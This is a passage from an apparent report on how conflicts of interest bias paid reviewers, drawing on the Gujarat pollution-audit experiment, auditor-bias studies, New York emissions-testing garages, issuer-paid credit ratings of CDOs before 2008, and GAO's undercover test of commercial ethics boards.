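The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters and remained over the limit. This fits the way the board punished violations, which meant that an honest audit exposed the dirtiest plants to the greatest risk of punishment. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

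The estimate for emissions is less secure than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations and was only marginally significant. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had records of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty.

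They put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant, including the auditors' extra work, the back-checks and the plants' new pollution equipment. They estimate the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They call both figures tentative, and the cost excludes what plants spent on running the equipment.

### Which change made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment is strong evidence that the whole package mattered, but much weaker evidence about any one part of it. It cannot show what would have happened if they had changed only who paid the auditors.

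They also doubted that the parts would work well alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants could still choose them, an auditor would gain by being known as lenient. If a regulator assigned auditors but let the price fall below the cost of sampling, auditors would have to invent readings or lose money. Higher pay alone would not have been enough either, because without back-checks an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. The treatment fee was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but an auditor who had previously skipped sampling would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees to take and analyze the samples.

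Nine of the 42 audit firms worked for both treatment and control plants in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firm, they found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a treatment plant than at a control plant. The difference over the whole sample was 15 points. The same firms reported differently depending on the terms of the job, so the new system did not work by attracting more honest firms. When the researchers also used the back-checks to adjust for actual pollution, the within-firm estimate had the same sign but was less precise (*p* = 0.12).

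The bonus appears to have helped. When it began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to control plants. Plants were gradually getting cleaner, so the sudden rise probably reflected more honest reporting. But this comparison was over time rather than randomized, and the researchers also reassigned auditors to plants at the start of each year, which could account for some of the jump. Treatment auditors had already reported higher pollution than control auditors throughout the first year, when their fee did not depend on accuracy, so the bonus cannot explain the treatment's whole effect.

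There is also tentative evidence that back-checks work even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor. When the colleges began checking control plants late in the second year, audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at control plants, which were still hiring and paying them. Economic models of reputation predict this. The final comparison may therefore understate the reform's effect, because the checks had made some control audits more honest.

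A parallel experiment suggests that inspecting plants more often is not enough by itself to reduce pollution. The researchers' report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), describes how retired officials doubled the number of government inspections at randomly chosen plants, from about two a year to four. The board cited those plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

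The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. False reports were also unusually easy to catch in Gujarat, because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same instruments. It is less clear how well back-checks would work for judgments about a trial's ethics or an AI model's dangers. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year in financial auditing, where a new auditor needs time to learn the client's books.

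### Bias without dishonesty

Auditors who write down readings they never took know they are lying, but a reviewer might also favor a client without realizing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If that is right, models in which a reviewer weighs a fee against the risk of exposure are incomplete, because a reviewer who sincerely believes a lenient verdict doesn't think there is a lie to expose.

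Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this in three experiments. The first involved 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, though nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into it. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those assigned to the investor. The difference, about 0.37 standard deviations, is modest but statistically significant.

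The auditors also gave their own view of the correct accounting. Those working for the company gave somewhat more favorable answers, but the researchers describe the difference as not significant. The paper's test statistic and *p*-value also don't match, so the result is best treated as inconclusive.

In some ways this was a hard test of the theory. No real client or fee was involved, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", which could have put the participants on their guard. The auditors had also recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. But they faced no consequences for getting a case wrong, so they may have taken less care than they would in a real audit.

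The second experiment used real money and 112 members of the public, in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, each advised by an agent. Everyone read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They had instructions to be as impartial as possible, and they earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of eight professors.

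The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a very large difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. The agents were assigned to sides at random, so the role itself must have caused the difference. They realized that their role had affected them but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by about $0.9 million and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million, which would account for only $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

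Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed fee of $9, some a share of the client's gains, and some a small fee plus any future business the client chose to give them. The type of pay did not significantly affect the private estimates. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by favoring their clients, favored them. But the experiment had only 56 agents, split across two roles and three kinds of pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The sums were also tiny compared with a rating agency's fees.

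In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent received the fixed fee, but agents differed in how well they knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some spent a few minutes getting acquainted. The private estimates again differed by role, at $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents. Agents who never met their clients leaned toward them by $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the others, but the difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.11). Agents were also overconfident, as 57 percent bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 percent of the estimates were.

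These agents acted as advocates before they judged, so the second and third experiments are a better model of a reviewer who also sells consulting to the client than of one who only reviews. The first experiment, where the auditors had only one job, is closer to ordinary review, and its effect was much smaller. Still, the results raise a doubt about reforms that change only the fee, because a reviewer on a flat fee may continue to think of the company as the client and see the case from its side. Random assignment by a regulator, as in Gujarat, changes whom the reviewer works for as well as where the money comes from.

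### Garages that compete for drivers

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions, and drivers choose which garage to use. The state fixes the price, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so a garage cannot undercut its competitors, but it can attract customers by passing their cars. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010 to see whether competition made garages more lenient.

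The test fee is only a small part of what a garage can lose by failing a car. Most testing facilities also do repairs, and owners of some cars spend more than $2,000 a year on service. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Failing a car can bring in repair work, but the driver can take the car elsewhere for the repair and retest. The garage therefore faces the same trade-off as the reviewers in the economic models, but many times a day and for small sums.

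Bennett and colleagues compared similar cars, adjusting for make, model, age, mileage and neighborhood. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. About 7 percent of cars failed, so one extra competitor meant that more than one in a hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The effect grew with each further competitor up to the sixth, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

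Cars might pass more often where there are more garages for reasons other than leniency. Nearby garages might, for instance, learn from one another how to repair cars better. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at cases where competition should not matter. Some facilities, such as those run by utilities or city governments, test only their own fleets and so have no customers to lose. Nearby competitors did not make these facilities more lenient. Competition also had little effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

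Competition raised pass rates significantly more for cars whose tests were easier to manipulate. Cars from 1996 onward have a computer that records faults, and a mechanic can erase the record just before the test. Erasing it also resets the car's self-checks, which take many miles of driving to complete. The rules let a car from 2000 or earlier pass with two incomplete self-checks but allow a newer car only one, so the trick is harder with newer cars. Better repairs cannot easily explain why competition had a larger effect on the older cars, which suggests that garages were manipulating tests.

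The study also supports the prediction that a new reviewer can lower standards. Garages in their first year of testing were more likely than established ones to respond to competition with leniency. They had few regular customers and couldn't offer an introductory discount. But the study is observational, and the leniency is inferred from pass rates, because nobody retested the cars as the engineers in Gujarat retested the chimneys. Drivers chose the garage throughout the main sample, so the results show that competition can make such an arrangement worse, but they don't show how strict the garages would have been if the state had assigned the cars.

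*Discretion and manipulation by experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, reports a pattern in vehicle tests like the one in Gujarat. The number of emissions readings drops abruptly at the legal limit. When a state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages in 2010, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Leniency persisted, which suggests that audits alone may not be enough when they seldom lead to a penalty and customers can always go to another garage.

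The inspectors had little to gain from passing a car. Most earned an hourly wage, and undercover operations had found few bribes to individuals. But Bennett and colleagues cite earlier research which found that inspectors who changed jobs adjusted to the pass rate of their new garage. This weakens the defense that the Canadian for-profit ethics board offered in 2006, that its reviewers earned the same whatever they decided. The company that employs or hires a reviewer can still lose the client, and it can let the reviewer know what it prefers without paying for a particular verdict.

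## Statistics and internal records on credit ratings before 2008

S&P began charging bond issuers in July 1974, four years after Moody's did. In the early 1970s, the two agencies therefore graded the same bonds while different parties paid them, and in 1974 S&P's source of income changed while Moody's did not. No economist has assigned bonds to rating agencies at random, as researchers in Gujarat assigned factories to auditors, so this change is the nearest substitute for an experiment.

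### Whether the payer affects the rating

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain why the difference disappeared, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

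The rise was small, averaging about a fifth of a rating category, according to Jiang and colleagues' summary of their study of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. That is equivalent to S&P raising one bond in five from A to AA and leaving the rest unchanged. They estimate that the higher ratings lowered the interest rate on the average bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade, such as those with weaker credit. This suggests S&P was accommodating its new clients.

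Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, offered a more favorable explanation. Issuers may be more willing to share private information with an agency they hire, and if that information was good, S&P was right to raise its grades. Bonsall found that when issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic about a company, it later earned higher profits. Issuer-paid ratings also became more accurate and timely predictors of default, compared with investor-paid ratings, after the switch to issuer pay.

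Both explanations could be partly right. Issuers share good news more readily than bad, so better information could raise grades on average. Private information also probably matters most for weak companies, but it is harder to see why it would matter most for bonds with high fees. Still, a bias of a fifth of a category is small enough that ratings could have become more accurate overall despite it.

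Decades later, Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began rating companies that were already paying S&P for ratings. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones started to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk, and the market reacted more strongly when S&P changed them. The companies still chose and paid S&P, so the improvement resembles what happened in Gujarat when back-checks began at plants that still hired their own auditors.

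S&P's ratings may have improved for reasons other than fear of embarrassment. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news after Egan-Jones began covering their companies, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. S&P may therefore have improved partly because it had more information. Egan-Jones also chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen those whose credit was about to warrant more attention. Under any of these explanations, S&P could give accurate ratings without changing who paid it.

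### AAA ratings beyond the agency's own model

The worst failures of the crisis were in structured products such as CDOs. Losses on a CDO's pool fall first on its lowest layer, or tranche, so the AAA tranche at the top is safe as long as the tranches below it can absorb the losses. Investors accept less interest on AAA debt, so the issuer has a reason to make the AAA tranche as large as the rating agency will allow.

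To decide how large that is, an agency simulates what could happen to the pool. It looks for a loss rate *L* so high that the pool has almost no chance of exceeding it:

probability(losses > *L*) ≤ *D*, and largest AAA share = 1 − *L*,

where *D* is the agency's default standard for AAA. Fitch's *D* for a seven-year CDO was 0.08 percent. If a pool has a 0.08 percent chance of losing more than 30 percent of its value, the lower tranches must make up at least 30 percent of the deal and the AAA tranche can make up the other 70. A separate simulation of the cash flows checks that the tranche would still receive its payments if the pool lost that much.

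In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the AAA share that a top agency's model supported with the share the agency granted in 916 CDOs. Griffin later identified the agency as S&P. Griffin and Tang (2009) report in an earlier draft that S&P granted a larger share than the model supported in 84 percent of cases, and 12.1 percentage points more on average. The increase was greatest for the fifth of CDOs with the smallest model-based AAA share, where the model supported 42.6 percent and S&P granted 69.4 percent. For the fifth with the largest, S&P added almost nothing to the model's share of about 85 percent. The AAA shares S&P granted therefore differed less between strong and weak pools than the shares its model supported.

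A gap between model and rating does not prove leniency, because the agencies had disclosed that a committee decided each rating and could consider things the model left out, such as the skill of the CDO's manager or insurance on the top tranche. But Griffin and Tang found that manager experience, insurance and other protections did not explain the adjustments, and that CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. If the committees had been adding useful judgment, the deals they favored should not have done worse.

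S&P also gave AAA ratings to CDOs that did not meet its own standard for AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2 percent of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA, one category lower. Around April 1, new deals began to meet the AAA standard, but S&P's follow-up reports on older deals kept using the looser one. In the draft, Griffin and Tang estimate that the looser standard increased the portion rated AAA by only 2.7 percentage points, much less than the adjustments did. They conclude that, because of both, the average AAA tranche had the protection of a BBB one. They use the usual difference in yields between the two grades to estimate that CDOs were overvalued by about $94 million each.

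These figures show that S&P went beyond its model, but issuers paid for every rating in the sample, so the study has no CDOs with a different payer for comparison. Separate work by Griffin and Tang from 2011 gets somewhat closer to the motive by comparing two groups of staff inside S&P. The staff who rated new CDOs used more favorable assumptions than the staff who monitored CDOs already sold. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the rating staff had followed the monitoring staff's procedures, about a fifth of the deals would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed S&P's main test. Bankers could threaten to take a new deal elsewhere, but the monitoring staff saw deals only after investors had bought them.

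Griffin has disclosed in later work that he owns financial research and consulting firms. This is a possible conflict of interest, although the central comparison is between S&P's ratings and S&P's own model.

### Large clients and profitable products

The economic models predict that agencies will favor clients who bring them a lot of business. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011) tested this on mortgage-backed securities. During the boom of 2004–2006, securities from large issuers sold at higher yields than similar securities from small issuers, and their prices later fell further. This held for AAA tranches as well as lower ones. Giving large issuers higher grades because their products were better would not have produced this pattern. The same grade evidently stood for more risk when a large issuer was selling, and the higher yields show that at least some investors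 knew this.

The pattern also appears across types of debt. *Treasury & Risk's* *Big Spenders Rank Higher* (2011) reports on a study of 30 years of Moody's data by scholars at Indiana University, American University and Rice University. Among issues that Moody's rated A, 27.2 percent of structured products defaulted, compared with 1.8 percent of corporate bonds and no sovereign debt. According to a summary by the journal Review of Finance, the most generous ratings went to the types of debt that earned the agencies the most. In 2005 they made 2.5 times as much from structured finance as from corporate bonds.

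This comparison can't isolate the effect of fees, because structured products were also newer and harder to rate. Most of their defaults came in one crisis, when thousands of securities backed by similar mortgages failed together, so the 27.2 percent overstates how many separate mistakes Moody's made. But buyers would have been badly wrong to assume that an A rating meant the same thing on a CDO as on a corporate bond.

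### Shopping, catering and the number of ratings

If issuers only shop for ratings, securities with one rating should do worse than securities with several. Catering by the agencies narrows that gap, because the second agency may have relaxed its standard to match the first. Economists have therefore tried to tell shopping from catering by comparing securities with different numbers of ratings, and their results seem to conflict.

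*Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) found that among mortgage-backed securities rated below AAA, those with one rating lost more than those with several, as rating shopping predicts. The yields of single-rated securities also predicted their losses, which suggests that investors priced in the pessimistic ratings they suspected issuers had left out.

Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, studied corporate bonds, where shopping for ratings should be hardest because the major agencies rate so many of them. He estimated how generously each agency tended to rate each company relative to the other agencies. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that tended to rate the company more favorably, especially if the bonds had only one rating. Issuers also often delayed less favorable ratings until after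 they had sold the bond. Bonds with upwardly biased ratings defaulted more often, although investors had demanded higher yields on them.

For AAA-rated CDOs, however, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that deals rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than deals rated by only one of them. The study covered 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. Investors accepted a slightly lower yield on deals with both ratings, as if the second rating made them safer. But after adjustment for the type of pool, the year and the yield at sale, the odds of a formal notice of default were about 63 percent lower for deals that only one of the two agencies had rated.

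A made-up example shows how both results can arise. Suppose 100 deals come to market, 80 strong and 20 weak. One agency would rate any of them AAA, while a stricter agency would give that rating only to the strong ones. If the stricter agency keeps to its standard, the 20 weak deals are sold with one rating, and single-rated deals do worse than those with two. If it lowers its standard to keep the business, all 100 deals can get two AAAs. The few issuers that still buy only one rating must then have another reason, perhaps that their investors don't insist on two, and their deals could easily be better than average.

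Mortgage-backed securities below AAA seem to have been in the first situation and AAA-rated products in the second. He and colleagues report that 93 percent of AAA mortgage-backed securities had two or three AAA ratings, and that those ratings agreed 97 percent of the time. In a 2013 seminar abstract from the Tinbergen Institute, they suggest that the agencies may have catered to investors who could not buy a tranche without several AAA ratings. For CDOs, Griffin and colleagues found that tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P made up 85 percent of AAA capital, and that the two agencies' grades matched for 96 percent of the capital both had rated. Issuers had good reason to want the second rating, because the lower yield on an average AAA tranche was worth about $1.5 million over seven years, while the fee for a rating was around $500,000.

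Up to 2005, CDOs with two ratings did about as well as those with one, or slightly better, but they did worse in the deals of 2006 and 2007. An earlier study by Benmelech and Dlugosz had found that single-rated securities did worse. Griffin and colleagues point out that it examined the securities in the CDOs' pools instead of the CDOs themselves, and that its data ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

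Comparing CDOs by their number of ratings still gives weak evidence of catering. Only 11 percent of the CDOs had a rating from just one of the two main agencies. When Griffin and colleagues looked only at Moody's downgrades and controlled for yields, they found no difference between deals rated by Moody's alone and deals rated by both agencies. Unmeasured differences between issuers who bought one rating and those who bought two could explain part of the result.

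### How S&P and Moody's came to agree

Griffin and colleagues had better evidence from 716 CDOs for which they could see both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' grades nearly always matched, but their estimates of how likely the pool's assets were to default differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of how strongly defaults would be correlated differed by 57 percent. When the researchers ran both sets of assumptions through the same model, the size of the AAA tranche differed by an average of 6 percent of the whole deal. This is a large disagreement, since the lowest tranches often made up only 2 to 5 percent of a deal.

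The agencies reached the same grades by adjusting their models' results. Suppose S&P's model allowed an AAA tranche of 70 percent and Moody's allowed 80. If S&P kept to its model, the banker could offer less AAA debt or drop S&P. On average, S&P's adjustment was about 7 points higher when Moody's model allowed 10 points more than S&P's. Moody's adjustment was about 3.5 points higher when S&P's model allowed 10 points more. The agencies did not discuss their results with each other directly, but the banker could tell one what the other was likely to say.

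Catering would produce this pattern, but it could also have an innocent explanation. S&P's analysts may have known something that their model left out and Moody's model captured, in which case they would have moved toward Moody's view without any pressure. Consistent with this, S&P also made smaller or negative adjustments when Moody's was the stricter agency and S&P had no business to lose. Griffin and colleagues reply that bankers probably designed deals to fit Moody's model, since the actual AAA tranches were closer to what it allowed than to what S&P's model allowed. If S&P's model would have allowed a larger AAA tranche than Moody's, a deal built to Moody's limit would look like a negative adjustment by S&P.

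The CDOs' later performance helps to decide between the two explanations. If S&P had adjusted its ratings because of something it knew, the adjusted deals should have held up. Instead, the odds of a deeper downgrade rose by 93 percent with each one-standard-deviation increase in S&P's adjustment, and more than doubled after the researchers controlled for the riskiness of the pool. For Moody's, the increase was 32 to 42 percent. S&P also tended to downgrade a CDO further than Moody's did when it had originally thought the pool riskier, although this result was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. The agencies seem to have returned to their own opinions after the deals were sold.

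Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every other interpretation, but the pattern of adjustments is much stronger evidence of catering than the number of ratings. The evidence also shows the limits of relying on buyers to protect themselves. Buyers of corporate bonds and lower-rated mortgage securities demanded some compensation for ratings that looked shopped, but the yields on AAA-rated CDOs did not reflect either agency's adjustments.

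### Whether more competition lowers standards

If agencies relax their standards to match a rival, the arrival of a new rival should lower standards further. In a 2011 article on competition and credit ratings, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn tested this using Fitch's growing share of the corporate bond market. They compared industries where Fitch had gained more business with those where it had gained less. Where Fitch was stronger, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted default less accurately. Griffin and colleagues summarize the article as evidence that the established agencies inflated ratings, with no sign of shopping.

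Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang disputed this in a 2015 re-examination. Fitch did not win business at random. If it did best in industries full of stable companies, which would have had high ratings anyway, a comparison across industries would wrongly blame Fitch for those ratings. After controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

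Their objection is serious and leaves the claim about corporate bonds in doubt, but it does not show that competition was harmless. Controlling for lasting differences between industries leaves less variation in the data, so a modest effect is harder to detect. Griffin and colleagues cite other work on corporate bonds that found some effects of competition. Kisgen and Strahan found that DBRS, a newer agency, gave more optimistic ratings before regulators officially accepted it. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann found signs of ratings shopping near the line between BBB and junk, where one grade can determine which investors are allowed to buy.

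The same objection does not apply to the evidence on CDOs, because Griffin and colleagues measured the pressure on each deal by the difference between two agencies' models, not by market shares. The models followed published methods that the agencies had fixed in advance. S&P competed with Moody's on every deal, but it had to go beyond its model only when Moody's model was more generous.

A rival's effect probably also depends on whether issuers can threaten to switch to it. An issuer unhappy with S&P could hire Fitch instead, but it could not replace S&P with Egan-Jones and control what Egan-Jones published. This would explain why Xia found that competition from Egan-Jones improved S&P's ratings. It also agrees with Wang and Xu's model, in which competition reduces ratings inflation once agencies can publish without being selected.

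### What rating agency staff wrote and said

The statistics cannot show what analysts were thinking when they made an adjustment, but former employees have described the pressure. Gary Witt, who managed a team at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, that banks were quite willing to threaten to drop an agency from a deal to win a disputed point. Eric Kolchinsky, who ran the Moody's group that rated CDOs of asset-backed securities, said he had managed to refuse only one especially questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Griffin and colleagues quote both men.

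Jerome Fons, another former Moody's manager, testified in 2008 that a drive to keep or increase market share had made the agencies "willing participants in this shopping spree". He said banks could easily play the agencies off against one another because the deals were so opaque and the winning agency stood to earn so much.

The agencies' internal documents are less conclusive than the testimony. The Securities and Exchange Commission examined more than two million emails for a 2008 report. In the most famous message, an analyst worried that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress that the SEC had found no evidence that his firm had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought he seemed to be right, because the evidence of mishandling amounted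 to little more than a few embarrassing emails.

We can learn almost nothing about how often analysts gave in from a few bad messages among two million, since investigators and journalists pick out the most striking. The message about cows doesn't mention a fee or a client, and it could equally be a complaint about a poor model or careless work. But the lack of a written confession is only weak evidence that analysts didn't give in, because an analyst can raise a rating to please a bank without saying so in an email. If Moore and colleagues are right that people often fail to notice how a conflict of interest affects them, some analysts wouldn't have known they had anything to confess.

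The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the agencies' records for its 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, and counted the new ratings issued in the days before the agencies began mass downgrades of mortgage securities in July 2007. In the first week of that month, S&P issued over 1,500 new ratings of mortgage-backed securities, almost as many as in an average month that spring. Moody's issued about 675 between July 5 and July 11, nearly double its recent weekly average. The subcommittee called the timing troubling and asked whether the agencies had rushed the ratings through.

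A count is harder to quote selectively than an email, but it doesn't establish a motive. Bankers who could see the market closing had their own reasons to hurry, and the agencies might have been handling a surge in requests they did nothing to encourage. Suspicion of the agencies would be stronger if the July ratings had turned out worse than ratings of similar securities from a few months earlier.

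The people who testified also had their own interests. Former managers may have wanted to distance themselves from the failure or may have left on bad terms, and Sharma was defending a company under investigation. None of them could say what would have happened if ratings had been paid for differently. The former managers' account is believable because it matches the adjustments in the CDO data, which Griffin and colleagues collected separately. Witt described banks threatening to drop an agency, and the agencies' adjustments were larger on the deals where such a threat would have been most credible.

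### Ranking risk correctly and still being too generous

Defenders of the agencies point out that their ratings still carried information about default risk. *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a report by the Washington think tank Progressive Policy Institute, finds that even among mortgage-backed securities and CDOs from the crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. The report concludes that the issuer-pays model gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives.

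The ranking shows that the agencies were not simply selling AAAs to anyone who asked, but it does not rule out inflated ratings. Suppose three securities have true default chances of 1, 10 and 30 percent, and an agency rates each of them two grades too high. The ratings will still rank the securities perfectly, but buyers who rely on them will underestimate the risk. Griffin and Tang's finding that AAA tranches had the protection of BBB ones concerns how high the grades were, as does the difference in default rates between A-rated corporate and structured debt.

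Abrantes-Metz (2013), in *Is There Misdiagnosis and Mistreatment in the Market for Credit Ratings?*, offers a better defense of the issuer-pays model. Issuers paid for both corporate and structured-finance ratings, but the failures were largely confined to structured finance, while corporate ratings performed about as they usually do in a recession. Issuer payment alone therefore cannot have caused the failures. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues found only a small effect on corporate bonds, and the large adjustments appeared in products that were complex, new and sold by a few big banks. Issuer payment seems to have done serious damage mainly when those conditions were also present.

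### Bad models and bad assumptions

Another defense is that the agencies made an honest mistake, one anyone could have made. Sharma told Congress that "virtually no one", including homeowners, regulators and investors, had anticipated what was happening. Griffin and Tang cite research by Longstaff and Rajan which found that investors had priced one index of corporate credit risk as if losses of 35 percent would occur once in 763 years. Other studies that Griffin and Tang discuss found that lenders had relaxed their standards or misreported the quality of mortgages, which would have misled any agency that relied on the lenders' data.

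Much of this must be true, because an agency that underestimated how far house prices could fall everywhere at once would have rated mortgage CDOs too highly whoever paid it. By the end of July 2009, agencies had downgraded 78.6 percent of the AAA tranches that Griffin and Tang studied in CDOs backed mainly by mortgage securities. The average adjustment was 12 points, and that much more protection seems unlikely to have saved most of those tranches. Neither study estimates how many it would have saved.

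However, errors in S&P's model cannot explain why S&P departed from it. The model was not very unusual, since Griffin and Tang could reproduce its results fairly closely with a simple standard simulation (the correlation was 0.82). But the correlation between the model's AAA share and the share S&P actually granted was only 0.49. An honest error about house prices also doesn't explain why S&P would grant more AAA ratings when Moody's assumptions were looser. Most likely, the agencies' models were too optimistic and competition for clients made the ratings more optimistic still. The models' optimism may well have caused more of the losses than the competition did.

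The incentives may have had some influence on the models too. Griffin and colleagues note that the wide disagreement between S&P and Moody's was itself a warning that nobody knew the right assumptions. An agency with less to gain from new deals might have responded by demanding more protection, but Griffin and colleagues cannot test this with their data.

### Would investor-pays have been better?

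Lucas (2023), who co-wrote a 2006 handbook on CDOs, accepts in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that ratings shopping leads agencies to rate debt too highly. But he argues that removing the reason to inflate ratings would not by itself make them accurate. Agencies would also need a reason to do the work well, and he suggests that income from investors might provide one.

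Recent comparisons of corporate ratings give him some support. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model produced consistently stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and had fewer sudden drops of several grades. Since S&P and Fitch are both issuer-paid, something other than who pays must also affect how strict an agency is.

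Investors can want lenient ratings too. An insurer must hold less capital against a highly rated bond, so it would ideally buy one with a good rating and the yield of a riskier bond. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022) describes research finding that Egan-Jones gave more favorable ratings to bonds with higher yields, especially the kinds insurers buy. An investor who already owns a bond would also like its rating to stay high. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned toward their investor clients' positions. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

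Other evidence suggests that the payer still matters. In *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, Badoer, Demiroglu and James found that investors demanded higher yields when a company's issuer-paid rating was better than its investor-paid one. Investors would have no reason to do this if they trusted both ratings equally. James discloses that S&P had paid him as an expert in litigation over structured products, which would give him a reason to defend issuer-paid ratings, but the finding counts against them.

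Xia's finding also complicates comparisons between S&P and Egan-Jones. If S&P became more accurate because Egan-Jones was rating the same companies, a study that compares the two afterward will overstate how accurate issuer-paid ratings would have been without an investor-paid rival. These comparisons also all concern corporate bonds, where the original problem was small. Lucas may be right that changing who paid the agencies would not have improved anyone's forecast of house prices. But S&P made larger adjustments to CDO ratings when Moody's model was more generous, and an agency that banks could not drop would have had no commercial reason to make them.

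## Investigations and inspections of commercial IRBs

A bad ethics review is harder to detect than a bad credit rating, because bond defaults are public. Ethics boards meet in private, and when a drug trial harms someone, it is often unclear whether the board should have foreseen the danger. Outsiders therefore know about commercial IRBs mostly from one undercover test, government inspections and former employees.

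### GAO's undercover test

In 2008, GAO investigators tried to get an ethics board to approve a dangerous study. They invented a medical device company whose only address was a mailbox, a researcher with a fake résumé and a counterfeit medical license, and a gel that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. Kutz (2009) explains in *Human Subjects Research*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, that the product matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices and that the research plan was deliberately vague in places. According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, the investigators based the plan on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market.

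The investigators sent the plan to three independent boards and communicated with them only by email and fax. One board noticed that the plan mentioned animal tests and asked for the results. Another asked for the diagram on which the researcher would record his incisions, and asked many questions about timing and locations. The investigators lacked the expertise to fake the answers, so they withdrew both applications. In later interviews, the manager of one of these two boards said she had worried that the device could cause sepsis. A member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously against it.

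The remaining board, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, asked only for minor changes, such as a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, and then approved the study by seven votes to none. According to its minutes, members thought the device "probably very safe" and saw no need for a risk assessment. They relied on the investigators' false claim that the FDA had cleared the device, although they could have checked it in an online database. They also never saw results from the animal tests.

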